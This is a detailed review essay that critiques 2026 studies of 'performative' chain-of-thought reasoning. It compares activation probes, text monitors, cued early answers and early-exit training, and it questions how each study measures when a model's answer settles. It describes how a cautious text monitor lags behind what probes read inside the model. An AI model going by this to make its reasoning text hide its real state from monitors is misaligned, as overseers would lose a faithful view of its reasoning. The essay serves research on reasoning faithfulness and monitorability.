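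The rate also doesn't measure the model's confidence, although reasoning is supposed to count as performative only when the model is nearly certain. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that, on forecasting questions, a model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning 67% of the time. But for two-thirds of the questions, reasoning also concentrated probability on the leading answer, a kind of progress that an accuracy curve can't show.

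### How firm is the split between easy and hard questions?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and mostly genuine on hard ones. R1's rates on MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond are far apart, but gpt-oss-120b's rate on GPQA-Diamond is more than half its rate on MMLU-Redux. Only R1 therefore supports the claim that the rate falls close to zero on hard questions. Noise may partly explain the gpt-oss-120b result, since that model writes fewer steps and its curves were rough enough to need the smoothing. The published rates lack the margins of error needed to check this. Poor transfer of the activation probe to GPQA-Diamond can't fully explain the result, because the early answer doesn't use the probe and still gives a rate of 0.185.

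Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine models on seven benchmarks with a different internal measure. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, to read the probability of the correct answer at each step. They then checked whether this probability was above 0.3 and whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks gave the same result on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches that their detectors flagged, 58.0% were steps where the internal reading was already stable while the text continued. This was the largest category on both easy and hard benchmarks.

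That qualifies the split but doesn't overturn it, because the 58.0% is a share of the mismatches. Hard questions could have fewer mismatches but the same mixture. Agreement on GPQA-Diamond was fairly high for most of the nine models, between about 70% and 81% of steps. Some of this agreement may come from questions the models got wrong, since a model that never approaches the correct answer, internally or in its text, counts as consistent at every step. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement ranged from 13% to 92% depending on the model, which suggests that difficulty is not the only factor.

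### A monitor with instructions to be cautious

The size of the gap depends on how readily the monitor gives an answer. Its instructions are to treat a discussion of the options as neutral evidence, to wait for phrases such as "so this seems correct", and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. When R1 answered a question about the phrase "New World Order", for example, the activation probe had high confidence from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went over the options several times. Under these instructions, the monitor should reply "N/A" for most of a trace like this.

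This can widen the gap even where the model has no early preference. A method that must always name a letter will match the final answer about a quarter of the time by chance, whereas a monitor that replies "N/A" can't match it. If these replies count as misses, up to 25 percentage points of the initial gap could come from the instruction. Because the monitor names a letter by the end, those points would also raise the performativity rate.

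Boppana and colleagues have a good reason for letting the monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer "N/A". It can answer many MMLU questions itself, so if it had to guess, it would often agree with R1 without any help from the text, which would tend to make the gap too small. One way to deal with both problems would be to run the monitor with and without the option to abstain, and to record what it guesses when the prefix is empty. As measured, the gap shows how much earlier the answer is available from the model than a cautious reader of the text would name it. The instruction allowing "N/A" doesn't by itself explain why R1's results differ between the two benchmarks, because the monitor had the same prompt for both.

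Boppana and colleagues also argue that we should expect a delay because of how these models learn. Training mainly rewards a correct final answer, which tends to keep the text relevant and roughly true but gives the model little reason to be brief or to state its conclusion early. They borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity, and argue that the model is not a cooperative speaker even though the monitor may be a cooperative listener. This makes it plausible that the delay is real, but it doesn't show how much of the measured delay comes from the prompt.

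### Does the cue produce the answer it is supposed to reveal?

The model processes the closing marker and every token of the cue before it writes an answer letter, and during those extra steps it may work out an answer it didn't have when the reasoning stopped. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that the model can gather information in these steps. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar objection to experiments in which a model must reveal a secret word in a guessing game. The reply shows which word the model favours once asked, but doesn't prove that it had chosen that word beforehand.

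The activation probe helps here because it adds no tokens. On MMLU-Redux it was also accurate from early in the trace, so at least some information about the answer was present without a cue. Where the two methods disagreed at the start of R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the early answer was right more often than the activation probe. This could be because the cue let the model finish working out the answer, or because the probe read only one layer and missed some information. For gpt-oss-120b on the same benchmark, the activation probe was right more often. The extra computation probably can't account for the main result, but it may make the answer seem ready earlier than it was.

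Activation probes can also mislead. Just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name, and a probe may detect this instead of the model's preference. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training separate probes for the next option the model would mention and for its final answer. On a synthetic reasoning task, they applied the probes to Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it mentioned a wrong option. The probes predicted the next mention with 96.6% accuracy and the final answer with only 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%.

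Han and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, using an attention probe on the full prefix as Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions in its thinking mode. This time the result was reversed, with accuracy relative to chance about 40 percentage points higher for the final answer than for the next mention. This supports the interpretation of the MMLU-Redux results, at least for a different and much smaller model. But the two tests differed in model, task and type of probe, so Han and colleagues can't say which difference reversed the result. It isn't safe to assume that an activation probe for the final answer always reads a decision.

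Mistakes of this kind could also affect how a model learns to write if the probe is used in training. *Drop the Act* (2026), for example, uses an attention probe to score how likely each reasoning step is to be performative, and applies those scores during reinforcement learning.

### Smaller models

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux experiment on four distilled versions of R1 to see whether larger models reason more performatively. They left out GPQA-Diamond because it was so hard for the smaller models that their choice of options collapsed.

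| Model | Average accuracy of the best activation probe |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 64.5% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 88.0% |

The final answer was readable earlier in larger models, and the gap between the activation probe and the monitor was smaller in the distilled models, particularly in the first half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a large model can recall many of these answers immediately, while a small one needs its reasoning to reach them. This fits the idea that what matters is how hard a question is for the particular model. But the distilled models differ from the full R1 in family as well as size, because they are built on Qwen2.5. The probes may also differ in quality. Boppana and colleagues tuned the probes' training settings on the full R1, and the probes for most layers of the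 14B model failed, possibly because their training was unstable.

In the 1.5B model, early answers did much worse than the activation probe along the whole trace, but they generally caught up as models got larger. Boppana and colleagues think the likely cause is that the cue is unfamiliar, since it ends the thinking at a point where the model would not have stopped. A small model may handle this badly. If so, a low early-answer curve in a small model partly reflects its trouble with the cue, and a study that relied on early answers alone could mistake this for reasoning that was still in progress.

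In the 14B and 32B models, early answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the cued answer follows whatever the model is currently working through. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a much larger drop on 100 addition problems. Two training stages of the 7B model Olmo-3-Instruct got 98% to 99% of the sums right with no reasoning, 17% to 22% when cued after two-thirds of a written solution, and 89% to 96% with the complete reasoning. Dalton warns against concluding that the model had lost the answer, because a half-finished calculation can push the reply towards an intermediate result even if the information needed for the full answer is still present. In such cases, a dip in the early-answer curve reflects where the reasoning was cut more than it reflects the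 model's progress.

### "Wait" and shifts in confidence

If reasoning is performative, its expressions of doubt might be too. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor model to mark every step of R1's reasoning that showed backtracking, a sudden realisation or reconsideration, typically through words like "Wait" or "Hmm". They then separated the traces in which the activation probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 0.9 throughout from all the others, and compared the two groups.

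Of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, 215 met this standard of confidence. They had 2.0 of these turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that the turning points reflect real uncertainty. In their abstract they even write that the turning points appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the activation probe's reading, which overstates a difference of about two to one. If R1's traces were all equally long, nearly a quarter of the turning points would be in the confident ones.

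The comparison also can't show that a particular "Wait" coincides with a change inside the model, since a hard question could independently lower the model's confidence and lead it to write "Wait" more often. Boppana and colleagues therefore looked within ten steps of a shift, defined as a 20% change in the leading option's probability from one step to the next. On MMLU-Redux, gpt-oss-120b reconsidered something in 59% of the windows after a shift and in 35% of those without one. R1 showed a similar difference. On GPQA-Diamond, the effect was absent for R1 and reversed for gpt-oss-120b. The results also changed a good deal with window size and threshold, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local link between shifts and reconsideration.

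In some traces, the text and the activation probe shift together. On a question about Python, R1 first leaned towards option B, then wrote at step 38 that the syntax differs between versions, and the probe moved to option C at about the same point. This one case shows that the text can track the model's progress closely, but it does not show how often that happens.

### Early exit with the activation probe

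The activation probe gives a probability at every position, so it can also be used to stop generation early. When its confidence passes a threshold, generation ends and the probe's prediction becomes the answer. This prediction is scored against the correct answer, not the one the model would have given. *Reasoning Theater* reports in its abstract that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The summary by Boppana and colleagues gives more detailed figures, and those for R1 use a threshold of 95%.

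| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The apparent gain for R1 on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about one question. Lowering the threshold to 80% saved half of R1's tokens on that benchmark and kept 97% of its accuracy. A confidence threshold like this works because the activation probe's confidence was close to its actual accuracy for R1 on both benchmarks. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, the probe was overconfident, perhaps because it was trained only on MMLU-Redux. The method also needs a trained probe and a fixed set of answer options, so it doesn't apply directly to open-ended problems.

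Stopping early shortens the reasoning whether or not the skipped part was performative, but the loss of accuracy is relevant to that question. Leaving out the last two-thirds of R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux reduced its accuracy by about 3% of the original value, which should not have happened if that reasoning was purely performative. Some of the loss may come from the activation probe's errors rather than the missing reasoning. Boppana and colleagues point out that if accuracy is the only goal, a model may do well to continue reasoning even when it is already confident. On that view, much of what they call performative reasoning could be a check that seldom changes the answer.

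## Locating the point where the answer settles

The accuracy curves in *Reasoning Theater* average over many traces. Other researchers look for the point in each trace where the answer settles and count how much text follows it. The result, which may suggest that the model wrote half of its reasoning after it already had its answer, depends heavily on how researchers define the settling point. Three papers from 2026 define it differently.

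In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal place the point where the answer settles at the first prefix from which the model gives the correct answer. Datta and colleagues place it where the early answer last changes. Scalena and colleagues place it at the largest single rise in confidence and call it the commitment boundary.

### One trace, three settling points

In an invented example, a trace has eight steps, which gives nine cuts. The question has four options, and D is correct. Confidence is the probability of the model's top option at each cut.

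| Cut | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answer | B | C | D | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Confidence | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The model first answers D at cut 2, and six of the eight steps (75%) come after that. The early answer changes for the last time between cuts 3 and 4, so it stays the same from cut 4 on, and 50% of the steps follow. Confidence rises most between cuts 5 and 6, from 0.60 to 0.95, which leaves only 25%. If $A_i$ is the early answer at cut $i$, $a^*$ the correct answer and $p_i$ the confidence, the three settling points are

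$$c = \min\{i : A_i = a^*\}, \qquad s = 1 + \max\{i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The first-correct rule is the most vulnerable to lucky guesses, because one correct answer is enough to set the settling point. If a model guessed independently among four options at each of its first five cuts, it would hit the correct one at least once 76% of the time. Real early answers are not independent, but the rule will still tend to place the settling point too early on multiple-choice questions. It also ignores later changes of answer. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) reports a case in which Qwen3-4B works out an angle in a pie chart. Its early answer is the correct 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, then changes to 106, and is 107 for good only from 1,573 tokens. Dalton therefore measures separately whether the model can give the correct answer at a cut and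 whether it also does so at every later cut.

The last-change rule avoids this problem and doesn't need the correct answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applies a version of it only to image questions that a model answered incorrectly, to see how early the model settled on the wrong option. But one late flip can move the settling point a long way. If the early answer at cut 7 of the invented trace were C, the last change would fall at the final cut, and the share of steps after settling would drop from 50% to zero. The spacing of the cuts also matters. Reading only the even-numbered cuts would give B, D, D, D, D, which hides the return to C and moves the settling point from cut 4 to cut 2.

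*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) used the last-change rule with one cut every 2,048 tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after the settling point on a set of hard problems, and 64% on a broader set. Cuts this far apart can miss brief flips, which makes the answer seem to settle earlier than it did. They can also register a change up to 2,048 tokens late, so it is unclear whether these percentages are too high or too low.

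The largest-jump rule always gives a result, even for a trace whose confidence rises steadily, because some step must have the largest rise. The result also depends on whether the curve tracks confidence in the top answer at each cut or in the final answer, which Scalena and colleagues leave ambiguous. Suppose D has a confidence of 0.10 at cut 3 of the invented trace, where C leads with 0.42. On a curve for D, the final answer, confidence rises by 0.45 to reach 0.55 at cut 4. This is larger than the later rise of 0.35, so the boundary moves from cut 6 to cut 4.

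### How much text follows the last change

Datta and colleagues applied the last-change rule to several Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b on four kinds of task: 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 mathematics problems with numeric answers, 1,000 requests to write a search query and 1,000 requests to choose a tool. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the early answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change.

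The table gives their results for this model by task. The second figure in each pair uses early answers smoothed to remove brief flips.

| Task | Answer never changed | Changes per trace | Share of tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 35.7% / 43.1% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 42.6% / 51.8% |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 64.7% / 44.7% |
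| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 41.3% / 56.6% |

The rate varied widely around the 32% average. Numeric answers changed in about four traces out of five, and the choice of tool changed in about one out of 40. The same model would have had a much higher average on a collection with more mathematics and fewer tool choices.

The two headline numbers also match the smoothed results, not the raw ones. In the raw results, averaged over the four tasks with each example weighted equally, the answer changes in 37% of queries, and about 510 tokens follow the last change. With each task weighted equally, the figures are 43% and about 550 tokens.

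The token figures seem to leave out traces whose answer never changed. By Datta and colleagues' formula, such a trace settles at the empty prefix, so all of its tokens come after settling. Qwen3-4B almost never changed its choice of tool, so the share of tokens after settling should be close to 100% on that task, but the table lists 41.3%. If the unchanged traces were left out, 760 tokens is an average over traces with at least one change, and the total amount of text after settling would be larger.

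#### What the smoothing does

Datta and colleagues smoothed the answers because many changes are brief flips that reverse within three steps. They report about three such flips per trace on multiple-choice and numeric tasks. Their detailed results for the Qwen3 models range from 1.2 to 2.3 on multiple-choice tasks and from 3.4 to 4.7 on numeric ones.

Their smoothing rule accepts a new answer only after the model has given it at $k$ cuts in a row:

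$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i = A_{i-1} = \dots = A_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde{A}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 3$ and B as the starting value, the invented trace becomes B, B, B, B, B, B, D, D, D. It now has one change instead of four, but the settling point has moved from cut 4 to cut 6, because D needs three cuts to qualify. Smoothing can also move the settling point earlier when the answer flips briefly near the end. In the sequence B, D, D, D, D, D, C, D, D, the raw answer settles at cut 7 and the smoothed one at cut 3.

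The rule uses only past answers, so it could run while a model is writing. But it can't detect a real change in the last $k-1$ steps. If a trace switches from B to D at the second-to-last cut and stays at D, the smoothed answer is still B, and the trace counts as one that never changed. This is most likely to matter for short traces. On search queries, where traces were short, smoothing raised the share of gpt-oss-20b's traces with no change from 75% to 97% at the high effort setting. Some of the changes it removed may have been real changes late in the trace.

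#### How far the result depends on the questions

MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, but Datta and colleagues kept the correct one and sampled three others. With four options, an early guess matches the final answer by chance 25% of the time, compared with 10% for ten, and a model can eliminate wrong options more easily. On the numeric task, they kept only problems whose answer is a single token. Since Qwen3 writes numbers digit by digit, this probably leaves mostly one-digit answers, which are easier to guess by chance. Both choices made the readout cleaner, but also made the early answer more likely to match the final one before the model had done much reasoning.

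Datta and colleagues repeated the measurement on harder questions from GPQA-Diamond, the 2026 AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. They report that 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the early answer last changed, again using smoothed figures. The raw figure for the AIME is 16%, so on the hardest mathematics in the study, most of the reasoning came before the early answer settled.

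More reasoning effort also meant more text after the answer settled. When gpt-oss-20b was switched from medium to high effort on numeric problems, the number of tokens after the last raw change rose from 307 to 824, and their share rose from 25% to 40%.

#### What an early exit costs

Nobody can know during generation whether a change in the early answer is the last one. Datta and colleagues therefore trained a linear activation probe to predict whether the early answer already matched the final one, and ended the reasoning when the probe's score passed a threshold. They compared this method with a gate that stopped the reasoning at random.

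On Qwen3-4B, a probe trained on all four tasks together saved 533 tokens on multiple-choice questions and lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. On numeric problems, it saved 502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Both are good trade-offs, because removing all of the reasoning would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numeric problems.

Larger savings reduced accuracy much more. In their main text, Datta and colleagues say that saving 1,000 tokens on numeric problems lowers accuracy by roughly 4%, but the full results in their appendix show a loss of 19 points when 1,048 tokens are saved and nearly 8 points when 861 are saved. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell 10.6 points when the probe saved 1,025 tokens, about the same as with random stopping at a similar saving. So the probe found some of the text after the last change,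 but it could not remove as much as the hindsight figures suggest.

According to Lorup, cutting each trace at its settling point would have preserved every answer while using 35% to 44% of the original tokens, but finding that point required the finished trace. It is not safe to stop a trace as soon as early answers agree, because *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often change their answer later.

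### The jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues located the largest jump in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Their questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles that require many steps of deduction.

In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, most confidence readings were close to either the level without reasoning or the level after the full trace. Across 3,119 of the model's traces, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second-largest. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the final answer usually emerges abruptly, often in a single sentence.

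The two peaks alone would be weak evidence for this, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose the log-odds of the final answer rise by 2 at every step, from −5 to 5. The probabilities are then 0.01, 0.05, 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99. Four of the six are close to 0 or 1, although the evidence grew steadily. The ratio of the largest jump to the second-largest is more informative. In this example it is only 2.1, and smaller, more frequent steps would bring it closer to 1. A ratio of 4.6 suggests that many traces do contain one unusually important sentence, at least for this model. Scalena and colleagues don't give the ratio for the other two models.

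The position of the jump differed mainly by model. It often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues therefore argue that model family matters more than question difficulty, the factor Boppana and colleagues had emphasised. But some of the Gemma results rest on few traces. On the AIME, Scalena and colleagues had 90 usable Gemma traces, and their rule against answers that share a first token would remove 51 of them.

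#### Why the shares are not comparable

Gemma's figure of 77% to 87% of tokens after the jump can't be compared directly with Datta and colleagues' 36% to 65% after the last raw change, because the two studies used different rules and selected different traces. Scalena and colleagues removed traces in which the model was already correct without reasoning, and Datta and colleagues did not.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with traces of equal length. On 50 it has the right answer from the start, and on the other 50 its answer settles halfway through. Across all 100 questions, 75% of the text comes after the answer settles. If a researcher drops the 50 easy questions, that figure falls to 50%, and the share of answers that never change falls from half to zero. Scalena and colleagues' results therefore can't be used to test whether most answers never change.

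#### What happens before the jump

Scalena and colleagues also labelled the answers that the model gave before it settled. They set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without reasoning and its confidence after the full trace. An answer that differs from the final one is a mid-guess if the model's confidence in it is above the threshold. When confidence is below the threshold, they treat the model as having no real guess. The threshold in the invented trace is 0.665, and the model's confidence in B and C never exceeded 0.42, so neither counts as a mid-guess.

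These mid-guesses suggest that the earlier reasoning contributes to the final answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b averaged 688 tokens in traces with at least one mid-guess and 306 in traces that went directly to the final answer. When the model solved the same problem more than once, its mid-guesses tended to recur. For a typical pair of traces, 71% of the values found in either trace appeared in both.

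Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check", and found them about as often after the jump as before it. A reader therefore can't tell from one of these words alone whether the answer is still open.

### Does the text after the jump matter?

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the jump epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. Their truncation results give this claim narrow support. When they cut gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces at the jump, the model still gave the same final answer in every trace they kept.

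They then tested the two parts of the trace by shifting a random share of the numbers up or down by as much as 5. In one condition they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the jump. In the other they kept only the text up to the jump and changed numbers in that text. Each time they cued the model for a new answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes after the jump | Answer kept, changes before the jump |
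|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier text clearly matters more. But the model does read the later text, since otherwise the first column would be 100% throughout.

The comparison between the columns is also imperfect because the conditions differ in how much text the model receives. When the changes come after the jump, the model still has the complete, undamaged derivation that precedes it, but when they come before the jump, the model has only the damaged part. Some of the gap could therefore arise because the model has a correct copy of the working, not because the earlier text matters more. A fairer test would keep the whole trace in both conditions. If the model then recovered its answer from an intact later part after the earlier part was damaged, that would show that the later text is useful.

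Copying may also explain part of the effect. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, a 2026 study of corrupted reasoning, small Qwen 2.5 models given a finished chain tended to copy an explicitly stated answer instead of following the steps. If gpt-oss-20b always copied the last statement of its answer, changing half of the numbers would change about half of the answers. Changes to the later part altered only 28% of answers, perhaps because the model could rely on other correct statements. Changes to the earlier part altered 73%, which is more than copying a single number would explain.

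Scalena and colleagues also trained an activation probe to detect when the model had reached its final answer, so that they could stop generation near the jump. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The probe seldom identified the exact sentence (in 27% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 4% of Qwen3-14B's), but it usually erred by stopping late, which is safer than stopping early. The signal carried over only partly to ZebraLogic, a new kind of problem for the probe, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and only 6% of the tokens were saved.

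### From a settling point to a training signal

*Drop the Act* uses the first-correct rule to train models to write less after they have the answer. Parekh and Goyal began with traces from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After every step, they cued the model to stop and answer, and a program checked the result, for example by running code against test cases. They labeled every step after the first correct answer 1 and all other steps 0.

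Cueing the model after every step throughout training would be slow, so Parekh and Goyal trained an activation probe to predict the labels. Given one step of each kind from new traces, the probe ranked the later, redundant step higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. They then froze the probe and a copy of the original model before further training.

That training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several traces for each problem and learns to favour the ones with above-average rewards. A correct answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Parekh and Goyal also ran each trace through the frozen copy and averaged the probe's scores over its steps. If this average $\bar{p}$ reached a threshold $\tau$, they set the reward to zero and took the trace out of the update. The weight of a trace in the update, called its advantage, is

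$$\hat{A} = \mathbf{1}[\bar{p} < \tau] \, \frac{\tilde{r} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the reward after filtering, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the group, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the first factor is 1 for traces below the threshold and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a group has four traces: a concise correct one, a padded correct one and two concise wrong ones. Without the filter, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With the filter, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.73, 0, −0.58 and −0.58. The padded trace has zero advantage, so the model learns only from the other three. The formula doesn't penalize padding, and a padded wrong trace doesn't get the negative advantage it otherwise would.

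Parekh and Goyal compared this with the same training without the filter. Their main measure is the share of reasoning that the frozen probe flags as redundant at a cutoff of 0.9.

| Task | Flagged, without / with filter | Accuracy, without / with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.6% / 0% | 77.8% / 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7% / 7.6% | 21.4% / 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% / 46.8% | 52.9% / 55.9% |
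| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% / 0.8% | 62.4% / 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarise this as a reduction of 11% to 100%. The 100% is a fall from three flagged traces out of 500 to none, and the 50% on MMLU-Redux is a fall from eight to four. The programming result is much stronger, but the number of problems solved there fell from 28 to 24 out of 131. They emphasise a different accuracy figure, the best validation score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. Each condition had only one training run, so neither difference establishes whether the filter helps or harms accuracy.

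The measure is also partly circular, because the probe that scored the result had shaped the training. To check this, Parekh and Goyal had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming traces from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% of the traces as faithful without the filter and 73% with it. The abstract in the conference listing of *Drop the Act* instead names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. A second judge compared pairs of traces and found the unfiltered model's more padded in 57% of programming pairs and 71% of arithmetic pairs. These checks make it likely that the writing really changed, though less on programming than the probe's scores suggest.

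Under the first-correct rule, a trace that never yields a correct early answer has no settling point, so none of its steps count as redundant, however repetitive they are. Parekh and Goyal found that accuracy was about 33% in the third of programming traces with the highest probe scores and 9% in the lowest third. They interpret the extra text as a confidence ritual on problems the model has already solved. But only traces with a correct early answer can have steps labeled redundant, so some of the association between probe score and accuracy follows from the definition.

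By contrast, a simple length penalty raised the flagged share from 26.7% to 37.4%, though it produced the shortest programming traces. Lorup found nearly the opposite when he trained Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct traces, without using early answers to choose them. The model wrote about a third fewer tokens, and 86% of the reasoning tokens it cut had come after the last change of answer. The studies differ in model, task, training method and measure, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

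Brown and colleagues used the last-change rule for training instead. They labelled a cut as a place to stop only if the early answer there and at every later cut matched the one at the end of the trace. They then trained the model to raise the probability of its closing marker at those cuts. On MATH-500, this reduced Qwen3-4B's token count by 40%, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. They also fine-tuned the model to imitate traces cut at the first stable answer. When both used about 2,350 tokens, this model was 87.5% accurate, compared with 93.6% for a version that had learned only when to stop.

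## Five wordings of the cue, and letting the model continue instead

A settling point measured from early answers also depends on the cue. A wording that brought out the final answer sooner would make the settling point earlier and leave more text after it. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) tried five cues on the same prefixes. They also tried free continuation, letting the model keep reasoning from each prefix without a cue. Free continuation reached the correct answer far more often than any of the cues did, and they conclude that models have the answer before they can output it.

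They tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort. Most results come from the 500 problems in MATH-500. They cut one trace per problem at every tenth of its length, from 10% to 90%. At each cut they added the same boxed cue that Scalena and colleagues used, and took the model's most probable tokens as the early answer. They also sampled eight free continuations from the same prefix and counted how many ended in the correct answer. Both methods need only the model's text, not its token probabilities.

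At the 10% cut, 34% of the early answers from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode were correct. On 70% of the problems, at least six of the eight free continuations were correct.

### An average and a share over a threshold

There are two ways to summarise the free continuations. If $s_j$ is the share of correct continuations on problem $j$, and there are $M$ problems, they are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{share over threshold} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[s_j \geq 0.75]$$

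Suppose all eight continuations are correct on seven of ten problems, and four of the eight are correct on the other three. The average accuracy is 85%, but only 70% of the problems pass the threshold. If five of the eight were correct on every problem, the average would be 63% and no problem would pass.

Wang and Zhu define the gap between free continuation and early answers using the share over the threshold, but their mathematical argument uses the average. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode at the 10% cut, they report a share over the threshold of 70%, and elsewhere they report success rates for free continuation of 75% and 82%. Subtracting the 34% for early answers gives a gap of 36, 41 or 48 points, but one of their tables lists 54.

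The abstract also reports that the cue fails in 42% of the cases where free continuation succeeds. The 42% is actually 208 of all 500 problems. If 70% of the problems (350) passed the threshold, the cue failed on 59% of those 350.

### What changes with the wording

Wang and Zhu tested five wordings of the cue on 100 MATH-500 problems with three of the configurations, placing each cue after the same 10% prefixes. The table shows the percentage of early answers that were correct, and the last row gives the average for free continuation.

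| Cue | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, not thinking | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Therefore, the final answer is" and a box) | 35 | 27 | 26 |
| Natural (similar to the boxed form) | 41 | 28 | 23 |
| Soft ("answer is") | 35 | 29 | 18 |
| Plain (a bare number) | 5 | 22 | 0 |
| Direct ("Final answer:") | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| No cue, free continuation | 80 | 78 | 94 |

None of these wordings closes the gap, since free continuation is ahead by at least 39 points in every case. Wang and Zhu write that this rules out format sensitivity, but the size of the gap is very sensitive to format. For Qwen3-32B it ranges from 39 to 75 points, and the best cue produced eight times as many correct answers as the worst. Someone who had used only the plain cue would have concluded that the model almost never has the answer after a tenth of its trace. With 100 problems, chance could explain the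 difference between 35% and 41%, but not the difference between 35% and 5%.

The table also doesn't show whether the cues succeeded on the same problems. For Qwen3-32B, the share of problems that at least one cue gets right could be 41% or higher. A sixth wording might also do better than all five.

Some of the failures look like faults in the readout rather than cases where the model had no answer to give. GPT-OSS-120B got none of the 100 problems right with the plain cue, but it got 26 right from the same prefixes with the original cue. On GPQA-Diamond, its early answers at the 10% cut were right 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that always named an option should not score much below chance, so some of GPT-OSS-120B's replies may not have been usable answers.

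Wang and Zhu argue that the gap grows as the cue becomes less natural for the model. They ranked the five cues by how far each departs from the text the model was trained on, and this ranking exactly matched the order of the average gaps. However, the ranking is a qualitative judgement, and the three smallest average gaps are within 3.4 points of each other. The order also changes between models. For Qwen3-8B the direct cue did worst, and for GPT-OSS-120B the original cue did better than the natural one. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim about format, because how natural a cue is depends on its wording.

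#### The missing closing marker

All five cues may share a problem that rewording can't fix. In Wang and Zhu's formula for the early answer, the cue comes directly after the prefix, with no marker to close the reasoning. If their code follows the formula, then for a model in thinking mode the cue is part of its unfinished reasoning, where a boxed number can be a passing guess.

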